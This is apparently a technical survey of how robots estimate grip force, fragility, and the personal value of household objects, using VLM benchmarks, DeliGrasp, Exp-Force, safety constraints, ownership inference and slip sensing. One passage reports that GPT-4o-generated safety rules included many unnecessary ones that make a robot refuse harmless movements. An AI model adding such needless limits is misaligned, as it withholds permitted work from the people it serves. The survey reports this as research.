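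Newer models are far more capable than InstructBLIP, but recent benchmarks cover physics more broadly, and none of their headline scores measures fragility alone. On *PhysBench* (2025), GPT-4o answered about 49 percent of questions correctly. In *PAC Bench*, Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) asked about properties that matter for handling, including weight, hardness and whether a container is sealed, and found large gaps. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 led the 66 models tested in *NewtPhys* (2026), where most others scored 25 to 35 percent. Gemini-3.6-Flash scored highest of the six models in *TriPhysBench* (2026), with an average of 0.50 out of 1.

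Many of these questions require a model to watch a scene, recall a law and calculate a result. A model can fail at that and still correctly rank a wine glass as more fragile than a door key, so the scores don't show that current models are bad at comparing fragility. *NewtPhys* does suggest that the vase's material may be harder to identify than a soft one. Soft objects visibly deform when something touches them, which helps a model identify the material, but porcelain doesn't.

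A few measurements can turn a ranking of objects into a numerical scale. *Monocular Vision Based Control Framework for Grasping* (2026) describes a network that estimates the logarithm of an object's stiffness from its name. In training, comparisons between pairs of objects raise the estimate for the harder one and lower it for the softer one, while measured stiffness values for some objects tie the estimates to real units. The method could in principle work for damage thresholds too, if someone broke enough objects to measure them. But because it uses only the name, it would give every "vase" the same value.

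### Guessing properties for a controller

In DeliGrasp, Xie and colleagues give GPT-4 a short description of an object, such as "empty paper cup", and ask for its mass m, friction coefficient μ and spring constant k, the force needed to compress the object by a given distance. GPT-4 then writes a short program that sets the target force to mg/μ and closes the gripper in steps.

The fingers start at the object's width, which a depth camera measures. At each step, the program

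- closes the gripper by a small distance Δx,
- raises the limit on the motor's force by 0.1 × k × Δx,
- reads the contact force, and stops once it exceeds mg/μ.

For the empty cup, GPT-4 guessed a mass m of 10 g, a friction coefficient μ of 0.4 and a spring constant k of 50 N/m. The target force is 0.01 × 9.81/0.4, or about 0.25 N. With steps of 5 mm, the force limit rises by 0.1 × 50 × 0.005 = 0.025 N at a time and reaches the target after about ten steps. GPT-4's guesses of k were off by an average factor of 6.5, but a wrong k mainly changes how fast the force rises, while a wrong m or μ changes where it stops.

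Xie and colleagues tried this on 12 delicate or deformable items, grasping each one ten times. They counted a grasp as a failure if the object slipped or showed the damage they had specified for it, such as creases in the paper cup or juice from the raspberry.

| Way of choosing the grip | Successful grasps |
|---|---|
| Properties from GPT-4, then the controller | 80% |
| Force and step sizes directly from GPT-4 | 70% |
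| Tightening when the object slips, starting at 0.5 N | 55% |
| Tightening when the object slips, starting at 1.5 N | 51% |
| Closing until the contact force reaches 2 N | 33% |
| Closing until the contact force reaches 10 N | 32% |
| Closing to the object's visible width | 29% |
| Closing with the gripper's full 16 N | 28% |

DeliGrasp's advantage comes from handling a wide range of objects. The slip-based method that started at 0.5 N succeeded every time with the taco shell and the empty cup, but never with the bag of noodles or the spray bottle. None of the six methods without GPT-4 picked up the raspberry, while DeliGrasp succeeded nine times out of ten. The comparison is a little unfair to the slip-based methods, because the gripper sensed force less precisely than the sensors those methods were designed for.

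DeliGrasp failed 24 times, and only three of those failures damaged the object. Ten of the 24 were attempts to lift a 900 g bag of rice. The formula gives a required grip force of about 26 N for the bag, but the gripper can apply only 16 N.

GPT-4 achieved this record even though it overestimated mass by an average factor of 2.5. Xie and colleagues reduced the factor to 1.35 by fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3.5 on comparisons from PhysObjects and prompting it to compare each object with lighter and heavier ones. The success rate then fell slightly, to 75 percent. The estimate for the 191 g bag of noodles improved from 500 g to 200 g, but the bag slipped more often. The overestimates had provided an unplanned safety margin. A designer would do better to estimate mass accurately and add an explicit margin that can depend on how much force the object can take.

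A language model's mass estimate can depend heavily on how the object is described. When "empty paper cup" was changed to "paper cup filled with water", GPT-4's estimate rose from 10 g to 250 g. The cups weighed 3.6 g and 106 g, so both estimates were more than double the true mass, but the ratio between them was about right. In this case a person had told GPT-4 that the cup was full.

Without that information, a model has to rely on appearance. *PhysCaP* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the masses of five objects weighing between 13 and 963 g, and it greatly overestimated the mass of an empty can. Adding the object's name and the raw torque readings from the robot's joints did not solve the problem. A short program that calculated mass from the same kind of readings got close to the true value for all five objects, so the readings contained the necessary information,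 but the VLM failed to use it.

### Learning from similar grasps

Shang and colleagues used soft fingers instead of DeliGrasp's rigid ones. They first asked VLMs for a force zero-shot, without any example grasps in the prompt. The models usually recognized the object, then guessed a friction coefficient and divided the weight by it, much as DeliGrasp does. The guessed coefficients were too low for soft fingers. A lower coefficient gives a higher force, which helps prevent slipping, but it was the main reason that the force for the cracker box was 2.75 times too high and crushed the box.

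Exp-Force, the method Shang and colleagues propose, replaces the guess about friction with the measured minimum lifting forces of their 129 objects. Collecting these measurements took about an hour of robot time. For a new object, a VLM first describes the size, apparent rigidity and surface from a single photograph. A second model converts the photograph and description into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the software finds the stored objects whose vectors point in the most similar direction. A VLM then estimates a force for the new object from its photograph and the photographs, descriptions, masses and measured forces of the closest matches.

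For the cracker box, the model cited a 612 g box of muffin mix and a 133 g toothpaste box, both made of similarly smooth, flat cardboard. The forces measured for those boxes already reflected how these fingers grip cardboard, so the model didn't need a value for μ. Removing the description of the gripper from the prompt increased the average error by at most 0.034 N, which suggests that the examples already contained nearly all the useful information about the gripper.

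In a test where no object served as its own example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error fell from 1.52 N with no examples to 0.43 N with six. GPT-5.2's fell from 1.86 to 0.56 N. Adding more than about ten examples helped little further, and randomly chosen examples helped less than similar ones.

Most of the improvement came from the measurements. Shang and colleagues also trained a small conventional network on top of a standard image model, using the same 129 objects, and its error was 0.50 N. So an hour of measurements and a simple network removed about two-thirds of the zero-shot error, and having a VLM reason about the examples improved the result by another 14 percent.

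They then tested 30 new objects on the robot, with five grasps each, using Gemini 3 Flash and seven examples. A force counted as too weak if the object slipped within a minute, and as too strong if it was more than three times the measured minimum or exceeded that minimum by 4 N. The share of suitable forces, those between these limits, rose from 63 to 87 percent.

| Objects | Too strong, zero-shot | Too strong, with examples | Too weak, zero-shot | Too weak, with examples |
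|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, over 100 g | 44% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Fragile, under 100 g | 20% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Bottles | 32% | 0% | 4% | 8% |
| Cylinders | 32% | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| Boxes | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Odd shapes | 40% | 4% | 4% | 24% |
| All | 34% | 1.3% | 3% | 11.3% |

Zero-shot grip force estimates were too high most often for fragile objects over 100 g, which include most vases. This happened less with light fragile objects because the models recognized them as delicate and chose forces near the gripper's minimum of 0.25 N. A heavier fragile object, such as a champagne glass, is heavy enough that a bad friction estimate can produce a large force.

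A "too strong" grip doesn't necessarily break the object. Park and colleagues calculated that an egg can withstand about twelve times the minimum force needed to lift it, so three times the minimum would leave it intact. But Shang and colleagues saw a paper cup crumple lightly at 0.5 N, while Park and colleagues calculated a median damage threshold of 6.4 N for a takeaway cup. The cups may have differed in thickness, and the calculation may not count light crumpling as damage. Still, the gap is wide enough to justify staying well below calculated thresholds until somebody tests them on real cups.

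When the model was given examples, more of the grips were too weak. A weak grip is usually easier to correct than one that is too strong, because a robot that senses slipping can tighten its fingers but can't repair a crushed box. Tightening corrected every weak grip in this experiment. With a vase, a weak grip is safer only while the vase is within a few millimeters of the shelf, because it will break if it slips out higher up.

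The stored forces come from one gripper, so a robot with different fingers needs its own hour of measurements. Exp-Force also predicts only the lower end of the safe force range, so it can recommend 1 N for a glass but can't predict whether the glass would crack at 3 N or 30 N.

### Rules for handling

A robot that grips a cup of water perfectly can still ruin a laptop by tilting the cup above it. Text is a good source of rules for avoiding such accidents, because the rules concern categories of objects and need no numbers. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o produces such rules and a conventional control program enforces them.

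The system builds a 3D map of the scene and labels each object. For each one, it queries GPT-4o about whether the item in the gripper may pass above it, below it, around it and so on, and whether the robot should move more cautiously nearby. It also queries whether the robot may rotate the item it holds. When carrying a cup of water near a laptop, the robot must keep the cup upright and out of the space above the laptop, and approach the laptop slowly. These restrictions don't apply when it carries a dry sponge.

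Each forbidden space becomes a smooth shape. For "above the laptop", the software fits a rounded box to the laptop and extends it upward beyond the robot's reach. It then calculates a value h, which is zero on the surface of the shape and positive outside it. The robot may move only in ways that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

In one demonstration, α(h) was h² normally and h²/4 when the robot had to be cautious, which reduced the permitted speed of approach to a quarter of its normal value. In both cases the permitted speed falls to zero at the surface, which keeps the robot from crossing it. Many times a second, the program takes the movement that a person or a learned policy has commanded and finds the closest one that meets all the conditions.

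Brunke and colleagues checked GPT-4o against a list of more than 50 correct rules. When they asked for all the rules at once, it found 78 percent of them, and only 29 percent of the rules it gave were on the list. When they asked about each rule separately, the figures rose to 99 and 60 percent. For a list of exactly 50, that would mean missing about one rule and adding about 33 unnecessary ones. The extra rules make the robot take detours or refuse harmless movements, which is usually less serious than spilling water on a laptop. The figures probably overstate GPT-4o's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until it did well on this list.

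When a person steered the robot to move a cup of water around a laptop and books, it broke a rule or risked a collision 59 percent of the time. Ordinary collision avoidance reduced this to 42 percent, and the full system reduced it to zero, as it did in every other scene. This shows that the control program works but not that the rules are complete, because the count covers only violations of rules the system already had. If GPT-4o's output omits the fact that a hot pan will mark a varnished table, putting the pan there counts as safe.

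The rules also depend on the labels, which the system uses CLIP to pick from a fixed list of object categories. Two vases get the same label and therefore the same rules, even if one is plastic.

### Objects that are not what they seem

Language models tend to describe the typical member of a category. Xie and colleagues tested this with four unusual objects, and each description included the detail that made the object unusual. The table compares GPT-4 Turbo using the original prompt to the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 using its comparison prompt.

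| Object | True mass (g) | Original estimate (g) | Original success | Estimate with comparisons (g) | Success with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger avocado | 306 | 200 | 20% | 300 | 100% |
| Wet sponge | 92 | 20 | 0% | 75 | 90% |
| Crocheted flower | 26.5 | 10 | 0% | 29 | 100% |
| Old-growth lumber | 925 | 450 | 0% | 1,000 | 100% |

GPT-4 estimated that an ordinary avocado weighed 200 g, and the original estimate for a larger one was the same. Models without fine-tuning tended to fail to account for words like "larger" and "wet" until someone spelled out what they implied. With the comparison prompt, the model first estimates the mass of a typical object and then the difference. This worked well with fine-tuning, but GPT-4 Turbo with the comparison prompt alone still failed every time on the sponge and the flower. All of these prompts required a person to notice that the object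 was unusual.

A replica is harder to judge because its shape suggests the wrong material. Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025), in *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, showed eight VLMs ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects, such as a hammer and a wing nut. The best model's score for matching human descriptions fell from 1.43 on the real tools to 0.60 on the plastic objects. One model described the black wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling, and another called a plastic bolt a firearm. The size of the drop is uncertain because the models were fairly small (they run on a single graphics card), the two sets contained mostly different tools, and each set had only ten objects. A robot that mistakes a plastic nut for chocolate would only handle it too gently, but one that mistakes a porcelain vase for a plastic copy could break it.

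*Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) reports that CLIP, which Brunke and colleagues use for labels, often struggles to distinguish real objects from look-alikes. Robot policies can make a cruder mistake. In an experiment in *PointVLA* (2025), two VLAs reached for a picture of a detergent bottle on a screen, and one kept trying to pick it up.

Surroundings can mislead newer models too. *SABRE* (2026) includes pairs of pictures in which an editor has replaced an expected object with one that doesn't belong in the scene. A model scored only if it identified both the original and the replacement. None of six recent VLMs did this in more than 10 percent of cases, although they scored 28 to 52 percent on questions about misleading textures. The benchmark keeps cases that earlier testing had shown to be difficult, so these results don't measure error rates in ordinary kitchens.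 They do suggest that a porcelain cup in a box of plastic toys is at particular risk.

DeliGrasp estimates an object's mass from a verbal description, so a false description would probably make its grasps fail. Calling an empty paper cup full would raise the target force from 0.25 N to about 4 N. In DeliGrasp's experiments, half of the grasps failed when the gripper closed on the empty cup until the force reached 2 N. Calling a full cup empty would make the cup slip. Xie and colleagues didn't test false descriptions, but both predictions follow from the formula.

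Repaired objects may be the worst case. A porcelain vase with its neck glued back on still looks like porcelain, weighs about the same and is still classed as a vase, so a model that doesn't see the glue line will answer as if the vase were whole. The experiments on DeliGrasp, Exp-Force and PhysObjects include no results for repaired objects. Performance on a related task isn't encouraging. *NoteVQA* (2026) collects questions that people posted with photographs on a Chinese social platform and that knowledgeable users answered. On jewelry and antiques, the best of nine VLMs got 56 percent right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest overall, got 38 percent. The benchmark favors difficult questions and has few in this category. Web search raised one model's overall accuracy by only two percentage points, perhaps because there is little information online about one person's brooch.

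A robot could cope with these errors if the models were less confident when they were wrong. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested VLMs, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, by showing them two example questions of one type and asking them to predict their accuracy on that type. The average prediction was about 84 percent whether or not the models could answer the examples correctly. The questions were about images in general, not fragility, but a robot that double-checks only when its VLM reports low confidence could easily treat the glued vase as sound.

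## Judging how much an object matters

A vase with a glued neck is weaker than an intact one, but the repair is also evidence that somebody valued it. A robot that sees the glue line should lower its estimate of the vase's damage threshold and raise its estimate of the vase's value. Most evidence about value is harder to find, because the value of a porcelain vase depends on who lives in the house and how they came to own it, while the density of porcelain is much the same everywhere.

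### What makes an object matter

A camera picks up some evidence about each of the things that can make an object matter, but it rarely settles any of them.

| What makes it matter | What a camera can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Type, brand and condition | Whether a bowl is an antique or a good copy |
| Replaceability | Signs of handwork or mass production | Whether any shop still sells it |
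| Personal attachment | A frame, an inscription, a repair | Who gave it to the owner, and when |
| Ownership | A name label, or whose desk it is on | Loans, gifts and sharing |
| Present use | A hand on it, or steam rising from a cup | That somebody will be back for it in an hour |
| Arrangement | Which objects stand together | Whether anyone put them there on purpose |

An object can lose its value without being damaged. Sweeping a half-finished jigsaw puzzle into its box leaves every piece intact but undoes several evenings of work. A house key costs little to copy but matters a great deal to someone about to go out.

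Suppose two identical mugs hang in a kitchen, and one was a gift from a friend who has since died. They are equally fragile, and a shop sells the same mug for $8. No model, however good, could identify the gift from a photograph of the mugs alone.

The robot can still do better than valuing both mugs at $8. Suppose it believes one mug in ten is a keepsake, and the owner of a keepsake would mind losing it as much as losing $500. The average value of a mug is then 0.9 × $8 + 0.1 × $500, or about $57. If the robot drops 2 percent of the mugs it moves, the expected loss is $1.14 per mug instead of $0.16. Most of that loss comes from the unlikely case that the mug is a keepsake, just as the unlikely case accounted for most of the loss with the object that was probably acrylic but might be glass.

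### Price

For mass-produced goods, price is the easiest of these to estimate. A vision-language model identifies the product, and the robot looks up its retail price. Antiques and jewelry are harder, because a small detail can separate an original from a copy worth a hundredth as much. The low scores on *NoteVQA*'s jewelry and antiques questions suggest that models would often miss such a detail.

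Even a correct price can overstate or understate how much an object matters to its owner. An unwanted present still in its wrapping may matter less than its price suggests, while the gift mug matters far more. Money is still a convenient unit because the robot needs some way to compare a mug with a carpet. It could ask what the owner would pay to avoid the loss. But richer people can pay more to avoid the same distress, so a robot that served several people and measured value this way would take more care of the richer person's things.

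### Common sense and a closer look

*Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot told to tidy a desk where somebody has built an elaborate Lego sports car. Most people would know to leave the car alone, even though taking it apart and boxing the bricks would be tidy. The researchers wanted a robot to make the same judgment without asking anyone.

Their system starts with a list of the objects on the desk. GPT-4 reasons about how to tidy each one and writes a yes-or-no question that would help, such as whether the car is made of Lego. It then picks the most useful of five camera angles. The robot takes a close-up from that angle, and InstructBLIP, which Gao and colleagues also used, answers yes, no or unknown. After up to five rounds, GPT-4 chooses one of five ways to tidy the object.

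Kwon and colleagues tested the system on photographs that 51 people took of 70 cluttered desks, counters and tables, with close-ups of 308 objects from all five angles. Five other people then voted on the best way to tidy each object. The researchers ran the system once with InstructBLIP and once with a person answering the questions in its place, and averaged the results.

| Compared with a version that | Advantage of the full system | Statistically significant |
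|---|---|---|
| asked no questions | 27.7% | yes |
| asked questions but saw only the overview picture | 6% | no |
| asked plain factual questions, such as a cup's color | 5% | no |

Kwon and colleagues' summary reports an improvement of 12.9 percent, which is the average of these three figures, so most of it comes from asking questions at all. The evidence for the closer look is weaker. Close-ups from angles chosen by GPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's accuracy on the follow-up questions from 52.0 to 56.3 percent, but always using the front view gave 56.7 percent. A current model would probably get more out of the same close-ups. On a real robot arm, the full system's advantage averaged 15 percent, but the test had only 11 objects, so a single answer changed the score by 9 percentage points.

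A close-up of the Lego car shows how much work went into it, which is good evidence that it would be hard to replace. The method helps less when the reason an object matters isn't visible. The prompt limited GPT-4 to questions that a picture could answer, and listed "is someone using this?" as an example of what not to ask. The five options also reflect the typical object. For one cup, the option for "chipped or cracked" is to throw it away, which makes sense for most chipped cups but would be a serious mistake with the gift mug.

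The voters were strangers judging photographs, and they agreed with each other only 67 percent of the time. Kwon and colleagues took questions that both the system and a human test-taker had got wrong, and had a participant suggest a preference that could explain each disagreement. One suggestion was that some dust on a game controller is acceptable, and another was that a keyboard should show no dirt. When the researchers added such statements to the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on seven of these questions rose by 86 percent, which corresponds to six of the seven. The participant was explaining the voters' answers and had no information about the owners. This shows that GPT-4 can apply a stated preference, but the robot still has to find out what the preference is.

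### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

People take care not to break what they care about, so an intact vase in a busy hallway is evidence that somebody cares about it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this into an algorithm. The robot sees a room once, after a person called Alice has been acting in it for some time. The algorithm assumes that Alice values each state of the room according to a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and that she usually, though not always, picks actions that lead to states she prefers. The weights, θ, are unknown. For any choice of θ, the probability of finding the room as it is now is

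p(room | θ) = sum of p(past | θ) over every possible past that ends in this room

The algorithm searches for the weights that make this probability highest, while a prior keeps them from becoming extreme. It then adds these weights to the reward for the robot's own task.

Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on one in five crossings of the hallway. The vase would then have a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, chance of surviving ten crossings. If Alice cares and walks around it, it will almost certainly survive, so an intact vase is about nine times as likely if she cares. But if the vase stands in a corner that Alice never passes, it survives whether or not she cares, and finding it intact is no evidence either way.

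Shah and colleagues tested both situations in small simulated rooms divided into squares. When the vase was in Alice's way, the algorithm gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot walked around the vase. In another room, the vase was far from any sensible route for Alice but on the robot's route. The weight was close to zero, and the robot walked over the vase and broke it. The robot did not break the vase when it used either of two simpler methods that penalize changes to the room, one of which was an impact penalty.

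This happened when the robot knew where Alice had started. When it treated every starting point as equally likely, some of the simulated pasts led past the vase, so the algorithm inferred that Alice had avoided it, and the robot went around the vase. Shah and colleagues call this counterintuitive, because the robot did better with less information. A household robot can't depend on this remedy, because after a month with a family it will know fairly well where they walk.

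In real homes, the failure would be worst for the objects that matter most, because people often put a treasured vase where nobody will bump into it. If the model also allowed Alice to move the vase, it might treat the vase's safe position as evidence that she wanted to protect it.

A near-zero weight can mean that Alice doesn't care or that there is no evidence either way, and the algorithm's single best estimate does not distinguish the two. Replacing that estimate with a full probability distribution would not be enough, because if the distribution is centered on zero, the expected loss from breaking the vase is still zero. The robot needs a prior from another source, such as a language model's association between broken vases and upset people.

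Consumption can mislead the algorithm too. In another simulated room, Alice had used one of two batteries to keep a toy train running. The algorithm correctly inferred that she wanted the train to run, but it also wrongly inferred that she didn't want batteries, because both preferences explain a missing battery about equally well. By the same reasoning, a half-empty bottle of good whisky might look like something the household wants to get rid of.

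These experiments relied on hand-written features and complete knowledge of how each action changes the room. A robot in a real house has neither.

### Arrangements

Shah and colleagues' method treats the current state of a room as evidence of what people want, but a tidying robot has to assume that at least some objects are not where people want them. *TIDEE* (Sarch, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot that tidies rooms it has never seen, using what it learned in training houses about where things usually belong. One network classifies each object as in or out of place from its appearance and from sentences such as "The alarm clock is on the sofa." A second network suggests a better place, and the robot looks for that place and moves the object there. Human judges preferred the rooms it tidied to those tidied by versions without some of this learned knowledge.

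Sarch and colleagues made rooms untidy with software that moved objects to random places and dropped or pushed them, so none of the misplaced objects had been left there for a reason. In a home, someone may have put an object in an odd place on purpose, such as a letter propped against the kettle as a reminder to post it, or a chess game that two people plan to finish. A robot with TIDEE's training would probably put both away. Users can correct it with an instruction, such as that they want the alarm clock on the bed stand, which the software turns into new training sentences for the classifier. That works for lasting habits, but it's a lot of trouble for an object that will only be there for a few hours.

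### Stored household knowledge

Somebody could also write down what the household cares about. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, October 2026), a set of simulated household tasks, provides robots with a text called household memory, which contains people's preferences and routines and where their things belong. One entry covers the Sprite and Oreos that a visitor called Alex usually has, and another covers the wallet and power bank that Emma needs when she works away from home.

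Current models can make good use of such facts. In one group of tests, a robot had to touch the object that fitted a description of somebody's needs. Robot policies working alone touched the right one in 1.7 to 25 percent of trials. When a coding agent controlled the robot, it touched the right one in 38 percent of trials with GPT-6 Astra, 60 percent with Claude Opus 5.5 and 80 percent with Gemini 4 Argon. Agents did much worse on whole jobs, and the best one earned about 21 percent of the available points for tidying a room. Most of the problems Mao and colleagues identified there were failures of movement, such as arm positions the robot could not reach, so they are weak evidence about how well the models understood the household.

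The household memory records where Emma's wallet belongs but not how much she would mind losing it. A note such as "the blue mug was a gift, wash it by hand" would add only one line, but that information is harder to get because few people list what they treasure. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of how people teach household robots about their belongings, notes that robots have difficulty acquiring such personal knowledge by themselves and so rely on users to teach them. Each question takes up somebody's time, so a robot can't ask about everything.

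### Ownership

Knowing who owns an object narrows down whose opinion to seek about its value, though it doesn't establish that value. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Is This?*, point out that the person using an object may have borrowed it, as when a child plays on a parent's computer. Their system gives GPT-4o each family member's role and occupation, a summary of who has used the object over the past year, and information about nearby and similar-looking objects. GPT-4o then gives each person an ownership score between 0 and 1. The scores don't have to add up to 1, since two people can own the same thing.

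The scores are not reliable probabilities, so the system uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning scores into a set of plausible answers. It works like this:

- For each of N objects whose owners are known, take the highest score that any true owner received and subtract it from 1.
- Sort the results from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.8 × (N + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
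- For a new object, keep everyone whose score is at least 1 − q.

With nine known objects, q is the eighth result. If q is 0.35, anyone who scores at least 0.65 counts as a plausible owner. A vase with scores of 0.9 for Mary, 0.7 for Bob and 0.1 for their son Tom would have two plausible owners, Mary and Bob. As long as new objects resemble the known ones, the set of plausible owners contains a true owner at least 80 percent of the time. Hashimoto and colleagues state the guarantee for all of an object's owners, but the first step uses only the highest-scoring owner, so the set can leave out a co-owner.

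When the robot remains very uncertain about who owns an object, it asks. In a simulated home with three people and 34 objects, the system identified exactly the right owners for 98.8 percent of objects. This result is very good, but the robot could ask up to 34 questions, one for each object, and the researchers assigned the owners and generated the usage records themselves. In one error they describe, the system attributed a cup of Tom's to Mary because its conclusions about other objects reinforced the mistake.

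Usage records are better evidence about everyday things than about treasured ones. Hashimoto and colleagues review psychology research showing that people feel more strongly that a thing is theirs when they control it, know it well and have put effort into it. A favorite pen would appear in the records every day, while an heirloom such as the bronze bowl might not appear all year.

Owners also expect other people to follow rules about their things. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that learns such rules from instructions and corrections. If somebody stops it from throwing an object away, it can also infer that the object probably has an owner. By Bayes' rule,

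P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that Alexis owns a cup, and the only relevant rule is never to throw away owned objects. The chance that throwing the cup away is forbidden is then also 30 percent, and being stopped raises the probability that Alexis owns it to 0.3/0.3, or certainty. If a second rule protects red objects and there is an even chance that the cup counts as red, the probability that throwing it away is forbidden is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Being stopped then raises the probability that Alexis owns it to only 0.3/0.65, or 46 percent, because the rule about red objects could also be the reason.

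In simulations with 20 blocks and three people, the robot had to throw away everything that the rules didn't protect, and it received a correction after each mistake. It averaged 6.3 mistakes, which is acceptable with blocks but would be too many with a family's photographs. A robot that assumed everything was allowed averaged 15.

The robot's handling of uncertainty is a bigger weakness. If it is 75 percent sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis and the user has set a threshold of 80 percent, it throws the wallet away. The same threshold applies to an empty soda can, although a mistake about the can does no harm. A robot that calculated expected loss would multiply the 75 percent by the wallet's value to Alexis and keep the wallet.

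### Choosing between human values

A robot that has learned an object matters to somebody still has to give that fact enough weight against its other goals. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents RobotValues, a benchmark of 8,707 household scenes with about 60,000 possible actions. In one scene, the robot is clearing a storage area and putting things into bins for donation or disposal, and the owner has stopped to look through a box of personal mementos. The robot has to choose its next action, and each option favors a different human value, such as efficiency, privacy or consideration for others.

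When Han and colleagues let ten vision-language models choose freely, the models tended to favor safety and fitting in with people's routines, and gave privacy less weight. The researchers then told each model which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65 to 80 percent of the time when that value matched their default choice, but only 13 to 25 percent of the time when it conflicted, which is about how often they would have succeeded by choosing at random.

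Misunderstanding explains only part of this. Even when a model correctly identified which value an action favored, it chose a suitable action in at most 29 percent of the conflicting cases. Fine-tuning one of the smallest models on these scenes raised its accuracy in conflicting cases from 18 to 78 percent. Most of the ten models have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the far larger models behind today's coding agents.

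RobotValues tests how models handle conflicts between human values, not how well they appraise objects. In the storage scene, a model can choose well without estimating what the mementos are worth to the woman, because she has visibly stopped to look. If she had left the room, the model would have had to judge the box by its contents. A direct test would compare a robot's estimates with people's own ratings of how much they would mind losing each of their belongings. Neither RobotValues nor the cluttered desks that Kwon and colleagues used includes such ratings. Language models generated the reactions of the people in RobotValues, and strangers voted on the desks.

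### When the household disagrees

A father tells the robot to recycle a cardboard castle that his daughter spent a weekend building from his delivery boxes. The castle's value lies almost entirely in what it means to her. Since value covers everyone concerned, the robot should include her loss when it estimates the expected loss, even if the father owns the boxes.

Tan and colleagues' robot settles disputes over objects according to who owns them. In a demonstration, one person told it to throw away an object it had identified as someone else's, and it refused. When that person claimed to be the sole owner, it obeyed. This makes the robot easy to correct, but it also lets anyone who lies about owning an object have it thrown out.

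Throwing something away usually can't be undone, so a cautious rule would let any one person have an object kept but require every plausible owner to agree before the robot discards it. The robot could take the names from the set that Hashimoto and colleagues calculate, but that set may omit a co-owner. It would also omit the daughter if she never counted as an owner of the castle, so the robot would have to add anyone with an evident attachment to the object. The drawback of this rule is that one person who never agrees to part with anything could fill the house with clutter.

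### Privacy

To learn what people treasure, a robot has to collect information that many of them would rather keep private. Hashimoto and colleagues' system records who used which object, to the minute, and can summarize a year of these records. They would help the robot identify the owner of a marker pen, but they would also show when the house is usually empty and who has stopped wearing a wedding ring. A list of a family's most precious possessions would also be useful to a burglar or to one side in a divorce.

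Han and colleagues cite studies in which privacy concerns affect people's willingness to use household robots, which makes the low weight their ten models gave to privacy more worrying. They generated the pictures for RobotValues partly because collecting data in real homes raises the same concerns. Realistic tests of appraisal would also raise privacy concerns, because they would need photographs of people's belongings and the reasons those belongings matter.

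A robot can often protect an object without knowing why it matters. The instruction "Don't move this box without asking Mary" protects a box of letters as well as a note about who wrote them would. The robot could also delete its usage records once it has worked out who owns what, although it would then have less evidence if an object changed owners. Teaching the robot gives people more control over what it learns than letting it observe them does. Someone who tells it to be careful with the blue mug chooses to disclose that one fact, whereas a year of usage records might never show that the mug was a gift.

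## Testing an object by careful contact

A robot can touch a vase to measure its weight and its friction against the fingers, and to get a rough idea of its stiffness. But the robot can't find the damage threshold by touch without damaging the vase, which limits how much it can learn by probing anything brittle.

### Tightening only when the object slips

Grippers built for delicate objects often find the minimum lifting force by trial, as in the Exp-Force measurements. They start with about the smallest grip they can control, lift slowly, and tighten a little at each slip. If F is the current grip force and δ the size of a step, each check changes the force to

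F + s × δ

where s is 1 if the object is slipping and 0 if it isn't. If the robot notices every slip at once, the final force is at most one step above the minimum.

Lifting slowly makes a slip nearly harmless. The gripper that Shang, Seo and colleagues (2025) describe in *FORTE* starts with a grip force of 0.25 N, lifts at 5 mm per second and typically detects a slip within a tenth of a second. By then the fingers have risen half a millimeter. An object that comes completely loose in mid-air falls about 5 cm in the same time.

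The trial also measures friction. If the 2.9 N container from the grip-force example slips at 4.5 N and holds at 5 N, its friction coefficient μ against these fingers is between 0.59 and 0.65. Soft fingers can hold much better. FORTE's soft fingers held a 2.27 N apple at an estimated grip of 0.5 N, which implies an effective μ above 2 even if each finger applied that force.

If one finger touches an object before the other, it can knock the object over. A push of about 2 N at a height of 20 cm tips over a 1 kg vase with a base 8 cm wide, unless the vase slides first. In the FORTE experiments, a person placed each object between the fingers, so the results don't show how often a robot would knock something over while reaching for it.

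### How fingers sense slip

FORTE's fingers, developed at the University of Texas at Austin, are soft 3D-printed frames containing air channels 2 mm wide. Bending a finger deforms the channels and changes the air pressure in them, which six sensors record 2,000 times a second. Software estimates the grip force from these readings with a typical error of just under 0.2 N. The grip starts at 0.25 N because, with an error that size, a lighter grip would be hard to distinguish from none.

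Rubber sliding over a surface tends to catch and let go, and each release jolts the finger. The software tracks how strongly the pressure vibrates at 10 to 50 cycles per second and reports a slip when that strength jumps within about 30 milliseconds. Looking for a jump works better than setting a fixed limit because the strength of the vibration differs from surface to surface. Shang and colleagues tuned the detector using an apple and a jam jar, then tested it on 31 kinds of object, lifting each kind ten times.

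| Objects | Fingers fully closed | 0.25 N, no slip sensing | 0.25 N, tightening on slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile and rigid | 33% | 91% | 97% |
| Fragile and soft | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Slippery | 89% | 31% | 89% |
| Everyday | 100% | 1% | 85% |
| All | 60% | 52.6% | 91.9% |

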